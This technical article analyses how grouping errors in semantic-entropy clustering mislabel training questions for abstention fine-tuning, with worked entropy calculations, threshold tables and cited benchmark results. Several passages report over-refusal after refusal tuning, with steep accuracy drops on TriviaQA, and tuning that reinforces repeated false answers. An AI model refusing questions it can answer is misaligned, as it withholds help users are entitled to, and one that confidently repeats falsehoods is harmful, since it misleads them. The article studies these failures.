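# How Errors in Grouping Sampled Answers by Meaning Mislabel Questions in Abstention Training

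## How sampled answers become "known" and "unknown" labels

Refusal tuning trains a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to answer the questions it can answer and to say "I don't know" to the others. It exists because language models hallucinate, producing false answers that read as fluently as their true ones. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) names medicine and law as fields where such errors can do real harm. According to the review of earlier work in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent large evaluations still show modern models abstaining poorly, and models tuned to abstain in one subject area often fail to do so in another.

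Refusal tuning uses ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a modest number of extra examples. Each example pairs a question with the text the model should produce, which is an answer if the question is labelled "known" and a sentence such as "I don't know the answer" if it is labelled "unknown". Every question therefore needs a label before tuning starts, and a wrong label trains the model to refuse a question it should answer or to answer one it should refuse.

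The direct way to get labels is to check the model's answers against reference answers. In the R-Tuning method, the model answers each training question once, and the questions it gets wrong are labeled "unknown". This requires a correct answer for every question, which can be expensive or impossible to get. It also mislabels some questions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can guess the right answer by luck, or give a right answer that fails the check because of its formatting.

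The alternative is to check whether the model's answers agree with one another. When asked the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it answers, a model that has learned the fact should give the same answer each time, perhaps in different words, while one that has not will tend to make up something new on each run. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations, meaning that they are wrong and also arbitrary, in that they change with the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect), although the prompt never changes. Labels of this kind need no reference answers because the procedure compares the model's answers only with one another, and it is possible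 to see that two answers differ without knowing which is right.

Agreement among sampled answers tracks correctness loosely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model and counted the distinct meanings among them. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the average was 1.89 meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The gap was narrower on CoQA, where the model can consult a passage, at 1.27 against 1.77. Researchers usually summarize such a gap with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for their meaning-based score over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for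 a score that ignores meaning. An AUROC of 0.790 still puts about one such pair in five in the wrong order.

Labelling questions by how much sampled answers agree also assumes that the spread of those answers measures how unsure the model is about the world. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that this is a further assumption, since the randomness in the answers comes from how the model generates text. They tested one such confidence score, the share of 16 sampled answers that agree, on two-step questions. On 31% of them, the model's answers agreed more for the whole question than for the second step alone with the first step already solved, which is logically impossible for a coherent set of beliefs. Either the model has no coherent beliefs on those questions or sampling does not reveal them. In both cases, agreement sometimes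 fails as a proxy for knowledge when it is used to label questions.

### Sampling the answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give nearly the same text. At a temperature of 1, it draws each token with the probability it assigned to that token.

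For each training question, Tjandra and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1 and used them only to measure disagreement. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which they call the standard response and later use as a training target.

Ten samples per question is a common choice. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 and saw no significant improvement beyond ten. There is less agreement on sampling at temperature 1. In their tests, the AUROC peaked at 0.5, because lower temperatures hide disagreement and higher ones produce incoherent answers. At 1.5, many answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, which no judge could usefully group by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, excluded the least likely tokens, and found that the details of the sampling mattered little.

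Sampling temperature can change the labels without changing AUROC, which depends only on how the questions rank against one another. If a higher temperature raised disagreement among the sampled answers to every question but left the ranking the same, AUROC would not change, but more questions would cross a fixed cut-off and become "unknown".

### Grouping the answers by meaning

Sampled answers can differ in wording but have the same meaning. R-Tuning-U, an earlier label-free method, measured disagreement over the exact text of the answers and labelled the most uncertain half of the questions "unknown". Under that method, a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" on one run and "Paris is France's capital" on the next looks uncertain. The remedy is to sort the answers into meaning clusters, which are groups of answers that count as saying the same thing, before measuring disagreement.

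Kuhn and colleagues sorted answers by entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They define two texts as having the same meaning if each entails the other, so two answers go into different clusters when one merely contains the other. For example, "He met a pie-man and a horse" entails "He met a pie-man", but the reverse is not true.

The algorithm then runs through the answers in order:

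1. The first answer opens the first cluster.
2. The next answer is up for comparison with the first member of every existing cluster. For each such pair, the equivalence judge (whatever component decides whether two answers mean the same) checks whether the old answer entails the new one, given the question, and whether the new one entails the old one.
3. If entailment holds in both directions, the new answer joins that cluster. If it holds in both directions for none of the clusters, the new answer opens a cluster of its own.
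4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every answer has a place.

Comparing each new answer with only one member per cluster saves work. Ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons of two checks each, while ten that all differ need 45. The shortcut is sound if matching is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. True sameness of meaning is transitive, but the matches found by a judge that makes mistakes may not be. The clusters can therefore depend on the order in which the answers arrive, because later answers are compared only with the one that opened each cluster. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no noticeable problem when they inspected their results.

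*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) lets an answer join a cluster if it matches any member, which makes joining easier. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the original rule, which compares the answer with a single representative of each cluster and requires entailment in both directions.

The judge must be given the question along with the two answers, because a short answer may not make a claim without it. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so it entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it makes the same claim as "The capital of France is Paris", so each answer entails the other. The two common kinds of judge receive the question in different ways.

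The older kind is an NLI classifier, a small model trained on natural language inference, which means sorting a pair of texts into entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa with about 1.5 billion parameters. They put the question before each answer and join the two results with a separator, so in the Paris case the input is "What is the capital of France? Paris" followed by "What is the capital of France? The capital of France is Paris". They then swap the two halves and run the classifier again to test whether the second answer entails the first.

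This input differs somewhat from the pairs of ordinary sentences the classifier was trained on, and small changes in format can affect its scores. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tried putting the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" around the texts to make short answers clearer. Entailment scores dropped across the board, even for nearly identical answers, and measured disagreement rose, so the paper removed the labels.

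The newer kind is an LLM judge, a large general-purpose model prompted in plain language. Farquhar and colleagues give the model the question, along with "Possible Answer 1" and "Possible Answer 2", and ask whether the first semantically entails the second. The model must reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. A second call with the answers swapped checks the other direction. They chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments, partly because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

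Tjandra and colleagues built labels with both kinds of judge, DeBERTa and the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the models they tuned on the two sets of labels performed differently. Their LLM prompt contains worked examples that set how strict the judge should be. In one, about whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair, the correct verdict is "neutral" on whether "He met a pie-man" entails an answer that adds a horse, a cow and a fox.

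### From clusters to a training example

With the clusters in hand, the pipeline reduces them to one number, the semantic entropy. Suppose that $M$ sampled answers fall into $m$ clusters $C_1, \dots, C_m$, and write $|C_i|$ for the number of answers in cluster $C_i$. Then

$$SE = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|C_i|}{M} \ln \frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

Each fraction is the share of the answers in one cluster. If all ten answers share a cluster, the only fraction is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the semantic entropy is 0. If each answer has its own cluster, the semantic entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

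Say that the ten answers to the question about France are "Paris" five times, "The capital of France is Paris" four times and "London" once. (The proportions come from an example in Kuhn and colleagues, whose second form of the answer is "It's Paris".) Correct grouping gives a cluster of nine and a cluster of one, and the formula gives

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

If the judge fails to match the short form with the long one, the same ten answers fall into clusters of five, four and one, and the semantic entropy is 0.94.

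This count-based formula simplifies the one from Kuhn and colleagues, which weights each cluster by the probabilities that the model assigned to its texts. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the count version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, for models whose probabilities are not available, and report that it performs about as well. Tjandra and colleagues use the counts for their labels.

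A question whose semantic entropy exceeds the threshold gets the label "unknown", and its training target becomes "I don't know the answer." A question at or below the threshold gets the label "known", and its target is the model's standard response, generated at temperature 0.1. The model then trains on both groups together. The procedure does not check whether the standard response is true. It also does not check whether that response belongs to the largest cluster, though with a low threshold it nearly always should.

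Tjandra and colleagues chose the threshold by training a model with each of nine evenly spaced values from 0.25 to 2.25 and keeping the value whose model scored best on held-out questions from the same source. The score counts right and wrong answers, so the method needs reference answers for the held-out questions, though not for the training questions.

Later work by An and Xu uses the same clusters in reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. Their model marks each of ten sampled answers "sure" or "unsure". It earns the reward for marking an answer "sure" if the answer's cluster has at least five members, or "unsure" if the cluster is smaller. Each question no longer gets a single label, but a DeBERTa classifier still groups the answers, so its mistakes affect the reward.

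### How a label can be wrong

An equivalence judge can make two kinds of mistake. A split error puts answers with the same meaning into different clusters, which raises the semantic entropy, as when the judge fails to match "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris". A merge error puts answers with different meanings into one cluster, which lowers the semantic entropy. OATML, the research group behind the method, gives an example in a blog post accompanying its 2024 paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Asked what encephalitis inflames, the model gave answers that included "brain" and "central nervous system", and the system treated the two as equivalent. The difference would not matter in many conversations, but here one answer is right and the other is vaguer. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% were clearly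 wrong.

A split or merge error changes a question's label only if it moves the semantic entropy across the threshold. A label flip occurs when a question gets the opposite label from the one a perfect equivalence judge would have given it on the same samples. In the Paris example, with a threshold of 0.5, correct grouping gives an entropy of 0.33 and the label "known", while the split error gives 0.94 and the label "unknown". The tuned model would then learn to say that it doesn't know the capital of France. With a threshold of 1, the same split error would not change the label. Merge errors lower the entropy, so they can teach the model to answer questions on which its samples disagreed.

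That definition includes the phrase "on the same samples" to separate grouping mistakes from two other sources of wrong labels, which would remain even with a perfect judge.

Using a small number of samples can mislabel a question even when every grouping is correct. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time. With enough samples, its semantic entropy would settle at 0.33 or more, so with a threshold of 0.25 the question should be labelled "unknown". But ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), which gives a semantic entropy of zero and the label "known". Two runs of the labelling would therefore disagree on this question about 45% of the time. OATML consider about five samples plenty for flagging doubtful answers. That may well be right for ranking many questions against each other, but assigning a hard label to one question near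 the threshold is more demanding.

A question can also be labelled "known" when the model repeats the same false answer. Ten identical wrong answers form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is zero and the question counts as "known". This grouping is correct. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains that repeated hallucinations should land in a single cluster because the judge's task is to detect whether answers mean the same thing, not whether they are true. But the training target for a "known" question is the model's own answer, so refusal tuning trains the model to keep giving the false one.

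How often a model repeats the same wrong answer depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for the model's wrong answers and 0.060 for its right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58, close to chance. TruthfulQA is close to a worst case by design, but the trend is unfavourable for ordinary questions too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that repeat stay as frequent or become more so. If that holds, a growing share of larger models' mistakes will be ones that agreement between samples cannot reveal, however good the equivalence judge is.

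An and Xu saw a version of this problem in their own setup, where a model could earn the confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and marking it "sure". They added a second reward for answers that match the correct one, so their method needs a reference answer for every training question after all.

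## How one wrong grouping changes a label

Suppose a model knows the capital of Australia and answers Canberra in all ten samples, though not always in the same words. With perfect grouping, the semantic entropy is 0 and the question gets the label "known" at any threshold.

If the judge fails to match one of the ten answers with the others, it produces clusters of nine and one, and the entropy rises to 0.325. If it fails to match two, the entropy depends on whether it matches those two with each other. If it does, the clusters have eight and two answers, and the entropy is 0.500. If it does not, the clusters have eight, one and one, and the entropy is 0.639. The three lowest thresholds that Tjandra and colleagues tried would give these cases the following labels.

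| What the judge does with ten equivalent answers | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Label at 0.25 | Label at 0.50 | Label at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches all ten | 10 | 0 | known | known | known |
| Splits off one | 9, 1 | 0.325 | unknown | known | known |
| Splits off two, together | 8, 2 | 0.500 | unknown | unknown | known |
| Splits off two, separately | 8, 1, 1 | 0.639 | unknown | unknown | known |
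| Splits off three, separately | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.940 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The lowest nonzero entropy that ten answers can produce is 0.325, so a threshold of 0.25 labels a question "known" only if all ten answers are in one cluster. A threshold of 0.50 allows one stray answer but narrowly excludes two, because clusters of eight and two have an entropy of 0.5004 before rounding. A threshold of 0.51 would have labeled the question "known". A threshold of 0.75 allows any grouping into two clusters, because the entropy of two clusters cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693.

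Now suppose the model does not know the capital, and answers Canberra five times and Sydney five times. Correct grouping gives an entropy of 0.693, so the question is "unknown" at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.50. If the judge treats the two cities as the same answer, all ten answers go into one cluster, the entropy is 0, and the question becomes "known". At 0.75 the merge error changes nothing, because the question was already "known" with correct grouping. The higher threshold tolerates split errors only because it also tolerates real disagreement, so this hardly counts in its favour.

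At the top of the threshold range, merge errors are the ones that matter. The highest threshold that Tjandra and colleagues tried was 2.25. At that threshold, a question is labeled "unknown" only if all ten answers differ in meaning, which gives an entropy of 2.303. If the judge wrongly merges any two of them, the entropy drops to 2.164 and the question is no longer labeled "unknown".

Some grouping errors don't change the label, because the entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters. For example, if nine sampled answers are Canberra and one is Sydney, the judge might put Sydney in the main cluster and a long-winded Canberra answer in a cluster of its own. It has then made two mistakes, but the cluster sizes are still nine and one.

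### From an error rate to a share of wrong labels

A small error rate per answer can become a large error rate per question, because the judge can make a mistake on any of several answers. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each answer after the first has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of being wrongly left out of the first answer's cluster.

With ten equivalent answers there are nine chances to fail. The judge gets through all nine with probability

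$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

so 37% of the questions that the model answers with perfect consistency end up with at least one stray answer. The probability of exactly one stray is $9 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^8 \approx 0.30$, which leaves 7% with two or more. At a threshold of 0.25, then, 37% of these questions would get the wrong label, and at 0.50, 7% would. Fewer than 1% would have the three strays it takes to cross 0.75. With a failure rate of 1%, the figures for the two lower thresholds would be 9% and 0.3%, and with a rate of 10% they would be 61% and 23%.

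The 5% error rate applies to each pair of answers, and each pair takes two entailment checks. If each check wrongly denied entailment 2.5% of the time, about 5% of the pairs would fail. On these assumptions, a judge that is right on 97.5% of its checks would still mislabel more than a third of the consistent questions at the strictest threshold.

The same two-way rule protects against wrong merges. When neither answer entails the other, the judge merges them only if both checks go wrong. With independent errors of 2.5%, that would happen to about one pair in 1,600. The rule therefore makes split errors much more likely than merge errors, at least when the mistakes are independent.

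### Why real errors come in blocks

Grouping errors within a sample are not independent. An NLI classifier gives the same output for the same two texts, and ten answers to a factual question may contain only two or three different strings. If the classifier cannot match "Canberra" with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it fails on every such pair in the sample, and all the long answers are excluded from the "Canberra" cluster.

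Whether a judge groups two answers wrongly depends heavily on their form. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* reports tests on sets of 1,000 pairs. NLI classifiers gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers of very different lengths, and 0.27 to a full correct sentence paired with the bare name from the answer key. Merge errors also depend on wording. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors, gave a mean similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that were identical except for the key fact. Vectors from inside a language model gave 0.87 to contradictory sentences with the same ending. A judge built on either kind of vector would be likely to merge "Canberra is the capital" with "Sydney is the capital" whenever the pair came up.

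Errors that come in blocks affect fewer questions than the independent estimate suggests, but they affect each one more severely. Suppose a model uses the short and the long wording equally often and the judge never matches them. About 98% of the time, ten samples will contain at least two answers in each wording, which gives an entropy of 0.500 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 would therefore reduce the share of such questions wrongly labelled "unknown" only from 99.8% to 97.9%, whereas under independent errors it cut the share from 37% to 7%. Taking more samples would not help either, since a hundred answers would divide between the two wordings in much the same proportions as ten. A threshold of 0.75 would label these questions correctly, but not ones with three wordings that the judge cannot match, since clusters of four, three and three give an entropy of 1.089.

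Blocks of errors may also be easier for the tuned model to learn than scattered ones. Tjandra and colleagues found that their models could not fit the training set exactly, even after training had converged, and they suspect this was due to the small number of adjustable parameters and the 2,000 training examples. A model that cannot memorize every label has to rely on regularities. Randomly scattered wrong labels might partly cancel out, whereas the model could learn a rule such as "refuse when the answer could be a word or a sentence." If this conjecture is right, two sets of labels with the same number of flips could do different amounts of damage.

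### A fixed threshold and a fixed share

Questions can also be labeled by treating a fixed share of them as unknown, rather than by setting an entropy threshold. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this for R-Tuning-U, treating the most uncertain half of the questions as unknown whatever their scores.

Under a fixed threshold, a split error can only change a question's label from "known" to "unknown", and it doesn't affect the labels of other questions. Under a fixed share, the number of "unknown" questions cannot change, so each time one question's label flips, another's must flip the opposite way. For example, if half of 1,000 questions are labeled "unknown" and a split error moves one question from rank 600 to rank 300, that question becomes "unknown". The question at rank 500 then becomes "known", although the judge made no mistake on it. Split errors alone therefore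 produce wrong labels of both kinds under a fixed share.

If a fixed share of questions is labeled for refusal, anything that raises all entropies equally leaves the labels unchanged, because only the ranking counts. But a fixed share ignores how much the model knows. A model that gave the same answer ten times out of ten on 600 of the 1,000 questions would still have to refuse 500, including 100 on which its answers never varied. Which 100 would depend on how the sorting breaks ties. Ties are common because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes.

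Tuning a fixed threshold can also correct for an equal rise in entropy across all questions. If sloppy judging added 0.3 to the entropy of every question, raising the threshold by 0.3 would restore all the labels, and trying several thresholds on held-out questions should find roughly the right value. This stops working when a judge puts nearly every answer in its own group, because all questions then score near the maximum of 2.303 and no threshold can separate them.

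No threshold can repair a rise that is confined to some kinds of question. Take two questions on which the judge behaves differently:

- The model knows the answer to one, but gives it in two wordings, five times each, and the judge fails to match them. The entropy is 0.693.
- On the other, the model gives two different one-word answers, five times each, and the judge groups them correctly. The entropy is again 0.693.

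The model learns to refuse the question it knows if the threshold is below 0.693, and to answer the question it does not know if the threshold is above 0.693. Tuning the threshold can only pick the less harmful mistake for the held-out questions, and that choice may be wrong if users later ask a different mix of questions.

The experiments of Tjandra and colleagues fit this account. To score a tuned model, they count its correct answers $C$ and its incorrect answers $I$ on $N$ questions, and compute the accuracy-engagement distance

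$$AED = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N - C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

which is 0 for a model that answers everything correctly and 1 for a model that answers everything wrongly. They gave each uncertainty score its own tuned threshold, including the exact-text entropy of R-Tuning-U, for which they dropped the fixed half. When the model had to answer in full sentences, the untuned model averaged 0.380 on held-out questions from the training source. Tuning on exact-text entropy made this much worse, at 0.521, and labels built with DeBERTa, the small NLI classifier, also did worse than no tuning, at 0.411. Labels from the Llama judge improved it to 0.364. With answers of a few words, where wording varies less, even exact-text entropy beat the untuned model, by 0.438 to 0.467. Other things differ between the two settings, so this is not proof, but choosing the best of nine thresholds clearly did not make up for a poor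 judge on sentences.

### What each error teaches the model

The direct cost of a split error that flips a label is a lost correct answer, and the damage may spread to similar questions.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, studied why refusal tuning makes models refuse too much. They report that accuracy after refusal tuning fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. One cause they identify is that some questions with similar internal representations in the model have opposite labels, so the model cannot learn the boundary between "known" and "unknown" and refuses questions on both sides of it. To check this, they matched each "unknown" question with the most similar "known" one, and found many near-identical pairs across several models and datasets. They labeled questions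 by checking answers for correctness, so equivalence judges did not cause these conflicts. But a split error creates the same conflict when it causes a question about the capital of Australia to be labeled "unknown" while one about the capital of New Zealand stays "known".

Judge errors do not explain all the refusals that follow entropy-based tuning. An and Xu tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the semantic entropy method on one dataset and tested it on others. On TriviaQA, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 24.0%. Refusing a question the model would have got wrong does not lower this figure, so the drop comes from lost correct answers. With R-Tuning, which takes its labels from reference answers and needs no clusters, the share fell almost as far, to 26.3%. Most of the loss must therefore come from something the two methods share, and split errors could account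 for only a small part of it.

When a merge error flips a label, the training target becomes the model's own low-temperature answer to a question on which its samples disagreed. If five samples were Canberra and five were Sydney, the target may well be Sydney. Tuning then makes this false answer more likely, whereas the untuned model gave it only half the time.

Training a model on its own low-entropy answers is safe only to the extent that low entropy goes with correctness. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own reasoning when its final answers have low semantic entropy. The method depends on the explicit assumption that the largest cluster is more likely to be correct when entropy is lower. Merge errors undermine this assumption by giving an entropy of zero to questions on which the model was guessing, so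 the filter admits them along with questions the model can answer.

The original R-Tuning-U limits this damage. Zhang and colleagues keep the reference answer as the target and append "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to it, so a wrong label trains the model to express the wrong confidence but never to give a false answer. This requires a reference answer for every training question.

Which error is worse depends on how one weighs a refusal against a false answer, and the score used to tune the threshold already includes such a weighting. In the AED formula, $N - C$ counts refusals as well as wrong answers, so it is never smaller than $I$. If a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and refuses 100, its AED is 0.316. If it refuses ten of the questions it had right, the AED rises to 0.329. If it instead answers ten of the refused questions wrongly, the AED rises only to 0.323.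 Choosing a threshold by this score therefore favors answering and tolerates merge errors. That may suit a trivia assistant, but a hospital would probably want a threshold that favors refusing.

A stray answer does less damage when a method doesn't give each question a single label. An and Xu's reinforcement learning method rewards "sure" for answers in clusters of at least five and "unsure" for the rest. If one Canberra out of ten is grouped separately by mistake, only that answer's reward changes. A five-five split between two wordings does no harm, because both clusters are large enough. But if three wordings form clusters of four, three and three, the model is rewarded only for calling all ten correct answers "unsure".

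The tolerance is also a problem here because if five sampled answers are Canberra and five are Sydney, both answers count as "sure", and only the additional reward for correct answers distinguishes them. An and Xu also remove questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training, so a merge error can exclude an uncertain question altogether. They list the hand-set cut-off of five among the method's limitations.

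## Paraphrases and answers of different length

When a model knows a fact, ten sampled answers stating it are rarely worded the same way. One may be a bare name, another a full sentence, and another a sentence with a date added. The equivalence judge should put them all in one cluster, but commonly used judges often do not.

Joseph Hoche, Quentin Guimard and Gianni Franchi studied this failure in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (September 2026). They argue that researchers have focused on formulas that turn comparisons between answers into an uncertainty score, while using models built for other tasks to make the comparisons. They tested three of these models on pairs of answers whose relation they already knew, then trained their own model and tested it on the same pairs.

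### The same fact in two forms

The pairs come from answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to questions in NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries with short reference answers. To test the effect of length, Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair is "Charles Darwin" and "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859." Another test pairs a correct sentence with the name alone from the answer key. The paired answers agree in both tests, so a low score indicates split errors.

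Two more tests use answers that contradict each other, so a high score on them suggests merge errors. In one, a language model rewrote a correct sentence with the key fact changed, for instance replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. In the other, a right and a wrong answer to the same question share their last four words. For example, one answer says that Heath Ledger "played the role in the film", and the other says that Jack Nicholson did, in the same words.

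| Pair of answers | Borrowed judge | Its mean score | Score of the trained encoder | Likely error of the borrowed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | NLI classifier | 0.29 | 0.80 | split |
| Correct sentence and bare name | NLI classifier | 0.27 | 0.57 | split |
| Correct sentence and bare name | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 | split |
| Correct sentence and copy with the fact changed | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 | merge |
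| Right and wrong answer with the same ending | Hidden states of the answering model | 0.87 | 0.35 | merge |

Hidden states are the vectors that a language model computes internally as it processes text, read here at the last token of each answer. The test that pairs right and wrong answers with the same ending is smaller than the others. The paper's main text gives 1,000 pairs for every test, but its appendix reports that only 491 questions produced such a pair.

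The NLI score averages two entailment probabilities, one for each direction. If the long answer's extra detail were the only problem, the classifier would give entailment from short to long a probability of 0 and entailment from long to short a probability of 1, for a score of 0.5. The score is only 0.29, so the classifier must often have given a low probability to entailment from long to short as well.

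A mean score sets a minimum on the share of pairs that a judge would split, though it does not give the share itself. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* joins two answers only if the entailment probability exceeds 0.5 in both directions, so every pair it joins averages more than 0.5. If the mean over all pairs is 0.29, the rule would join at most 58% of them and split at least 42%. For sentences paired with bare names, it would split at least 47%. These shares would be higher if any of the split pairs scored above zero. However, the length test uses the most extreme pair for each question, and two answers picked at random would differ less.

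The sentence encoder did worse than a judge biased in one direction. It gave average scores of 0.36 to pairs that agree and 0.91 to pairs that contradict, because its score depends on overall wording and topic. If typical pairs lie near these averages, any cut-off low enough to group Darwin's name with the sentence about Darwin would also group Darwin with Wallace.

### Why entailment splits long answers from short ones

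The long answer about Darwin entails the short one, but the short one does not entail the long one because it leaves out 1859. The clustering rule requires entailment in both directions, so even a perfect NLI classifier would split this pair every time. For labelling, it is more useful to check whether both answers name the same author, although this is harder to settle when the added detail bears on what the user asked.

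Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three pairs of correct answers that fail the two-way test with DeBERTa as the classifier:

- On the function of mitochondria, one answer has them "produce energy for the cells" and the other has them provide energy "to cells in the body". Grewal and colleagues blame the last three words, which make the second statement narrower.
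- On what happens to heated ice, one answer has it boil "after becoming water" and the other has it melt "before boiling". The events and their order are the same, but the sentences start from opposite ends. A strict reader could still object that ice taken off the heat once it melts has also melted before boiling, so the second answer does not guarantee that anything boils.
- On what mammals have in common, one answer says that they are warm-blooded "and have hair or fur". The other adds "(like humans and dogs)" and mentions only hair. Grewal and colleagues blame the added examples, but the missing fur could have blocked the entailment too.

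The classifier returns only a verdict, and they did not change the wording one piece at a time, so these explanations remain guesses. To support the claim that the answers are equivalent, they report cosine similarities of 0.974, 0.893 and 0.927 from a sentence encoder. These scores are weak evidence, because a different encoder averaged 0.91 on the contradictory pairs about Darwin and Wallace.

Hedges and denials also cause splits. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun. Three say Earth, two say Saturn and one says Mars, so there should be three clusters. Clustering by two-way entailment gives five, because it separates "I think it could be Earth" from "It is Earth", and "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn". This raises the semantic entropy from 1.01 to 1.56, where the maximum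 for six answers is 1.79. Abdaljalil and colleagues explain that the plain Saturn answer does not entail the denial of Earth. But only one planet can be third, so the two Saturn answers do entail each other when read with the question, and the classifier missed this. Separating the hedged answer is less clearly a mistake, because a model that says "I think it could be" may be less sure.

In the worst case, answer length can hide complete agreement. When *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* clustered raw answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. The entropy was near its maximum, as if almost every answer meant something different. With ten samples, a question at maximum entropy is labeled "unknown" at every threshold that Tjandra and colleagues tried. The routing paper's fix was to cut each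 answer down to its final claim before clustering.

Grewal and colleagues also measured how often semantic entropy flags correct answers as uncertain. They sampled five short answers per question on NQ-Open and, for each model, used the entropy cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy flagged 35% of the correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, 33% for Phi 3.5 and 44% for Mistral 7B. Their own score, which averages the cosine similarity between answers instead of clustering them, flagged 22%, 24% and 26%.

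On Llama, their score accepted 12 percentage points more of the correct answers, but also 10 points more of the wrong ones. Fixing splits alone would mostly have raised acceptance of correct answers, so part of the improvement probably comes from treating different answers as similar. Semantic entropy may also have flagged some correct answers because the model's samples really did disagree.

A judge that takes instructions can be told to ignore an answer's length. *VISTA* (2026), for example, instructs its LLM judge to ignore differences in wording or level of detail and compare the core claims. An NLI classifier can't be instructed this way, so Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement.

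### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

The replacement reads the question and one answer together and turns them into a single vector. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Each answer needs one pass through the encoder, so 20 answers take 20 passes, while an NLI classifier may need up to 380 to check every pair in both directions. Hoche and colleagues report that the comparisons took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question instead of 1.1 to 1.2. Abdaljalil and colleagues and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also join the question to each answer before encoding, so the new part of Hoche and colleagues' method is the training.

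Training an encoder to recognize equivalent answers would normally take people to mark which pairs are equivalent. Hoche and colleagues avoided this with the following procedure:

1. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of the 3,160 validation questions in NQ-Open.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct or incorrect.
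3. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer.
4. From each of these questions they drew a triplet, consisting of a correct answer $a$, another correct answer $p$ and an incorrect answer $n$.

The encoder then trains to reduce the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two answers. The loss reaches zero once the two correct answers are at least 0.2 more similar to each other than the correct answer $a$ is to the incorrect one. If an encoder gave 0.36 to the two correct answers and 0.91 to the right and wrong ones, the loss would be 0.75. Since all three answers address the same question, they share a topic and often a sentence structure, and the encoder can lower the loss only by attending to the part that makes one of them wrong.

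Training an encoder to separate answers with different meanings matters more than training it to match paraphrases. Hoche and colleagues compared versions of the training using a score that measures how widely the answer vectors spread, without forming clusters. The untrained encoder had a mean AUROC of 0.679. Training only on pairs of correct answers lowered it to 0.650. Adding answers to unrelated questions as the contrast raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. An encoder trained only to pull paraphrases together seems to place all answers close together, which replaces split errors with merge errors.

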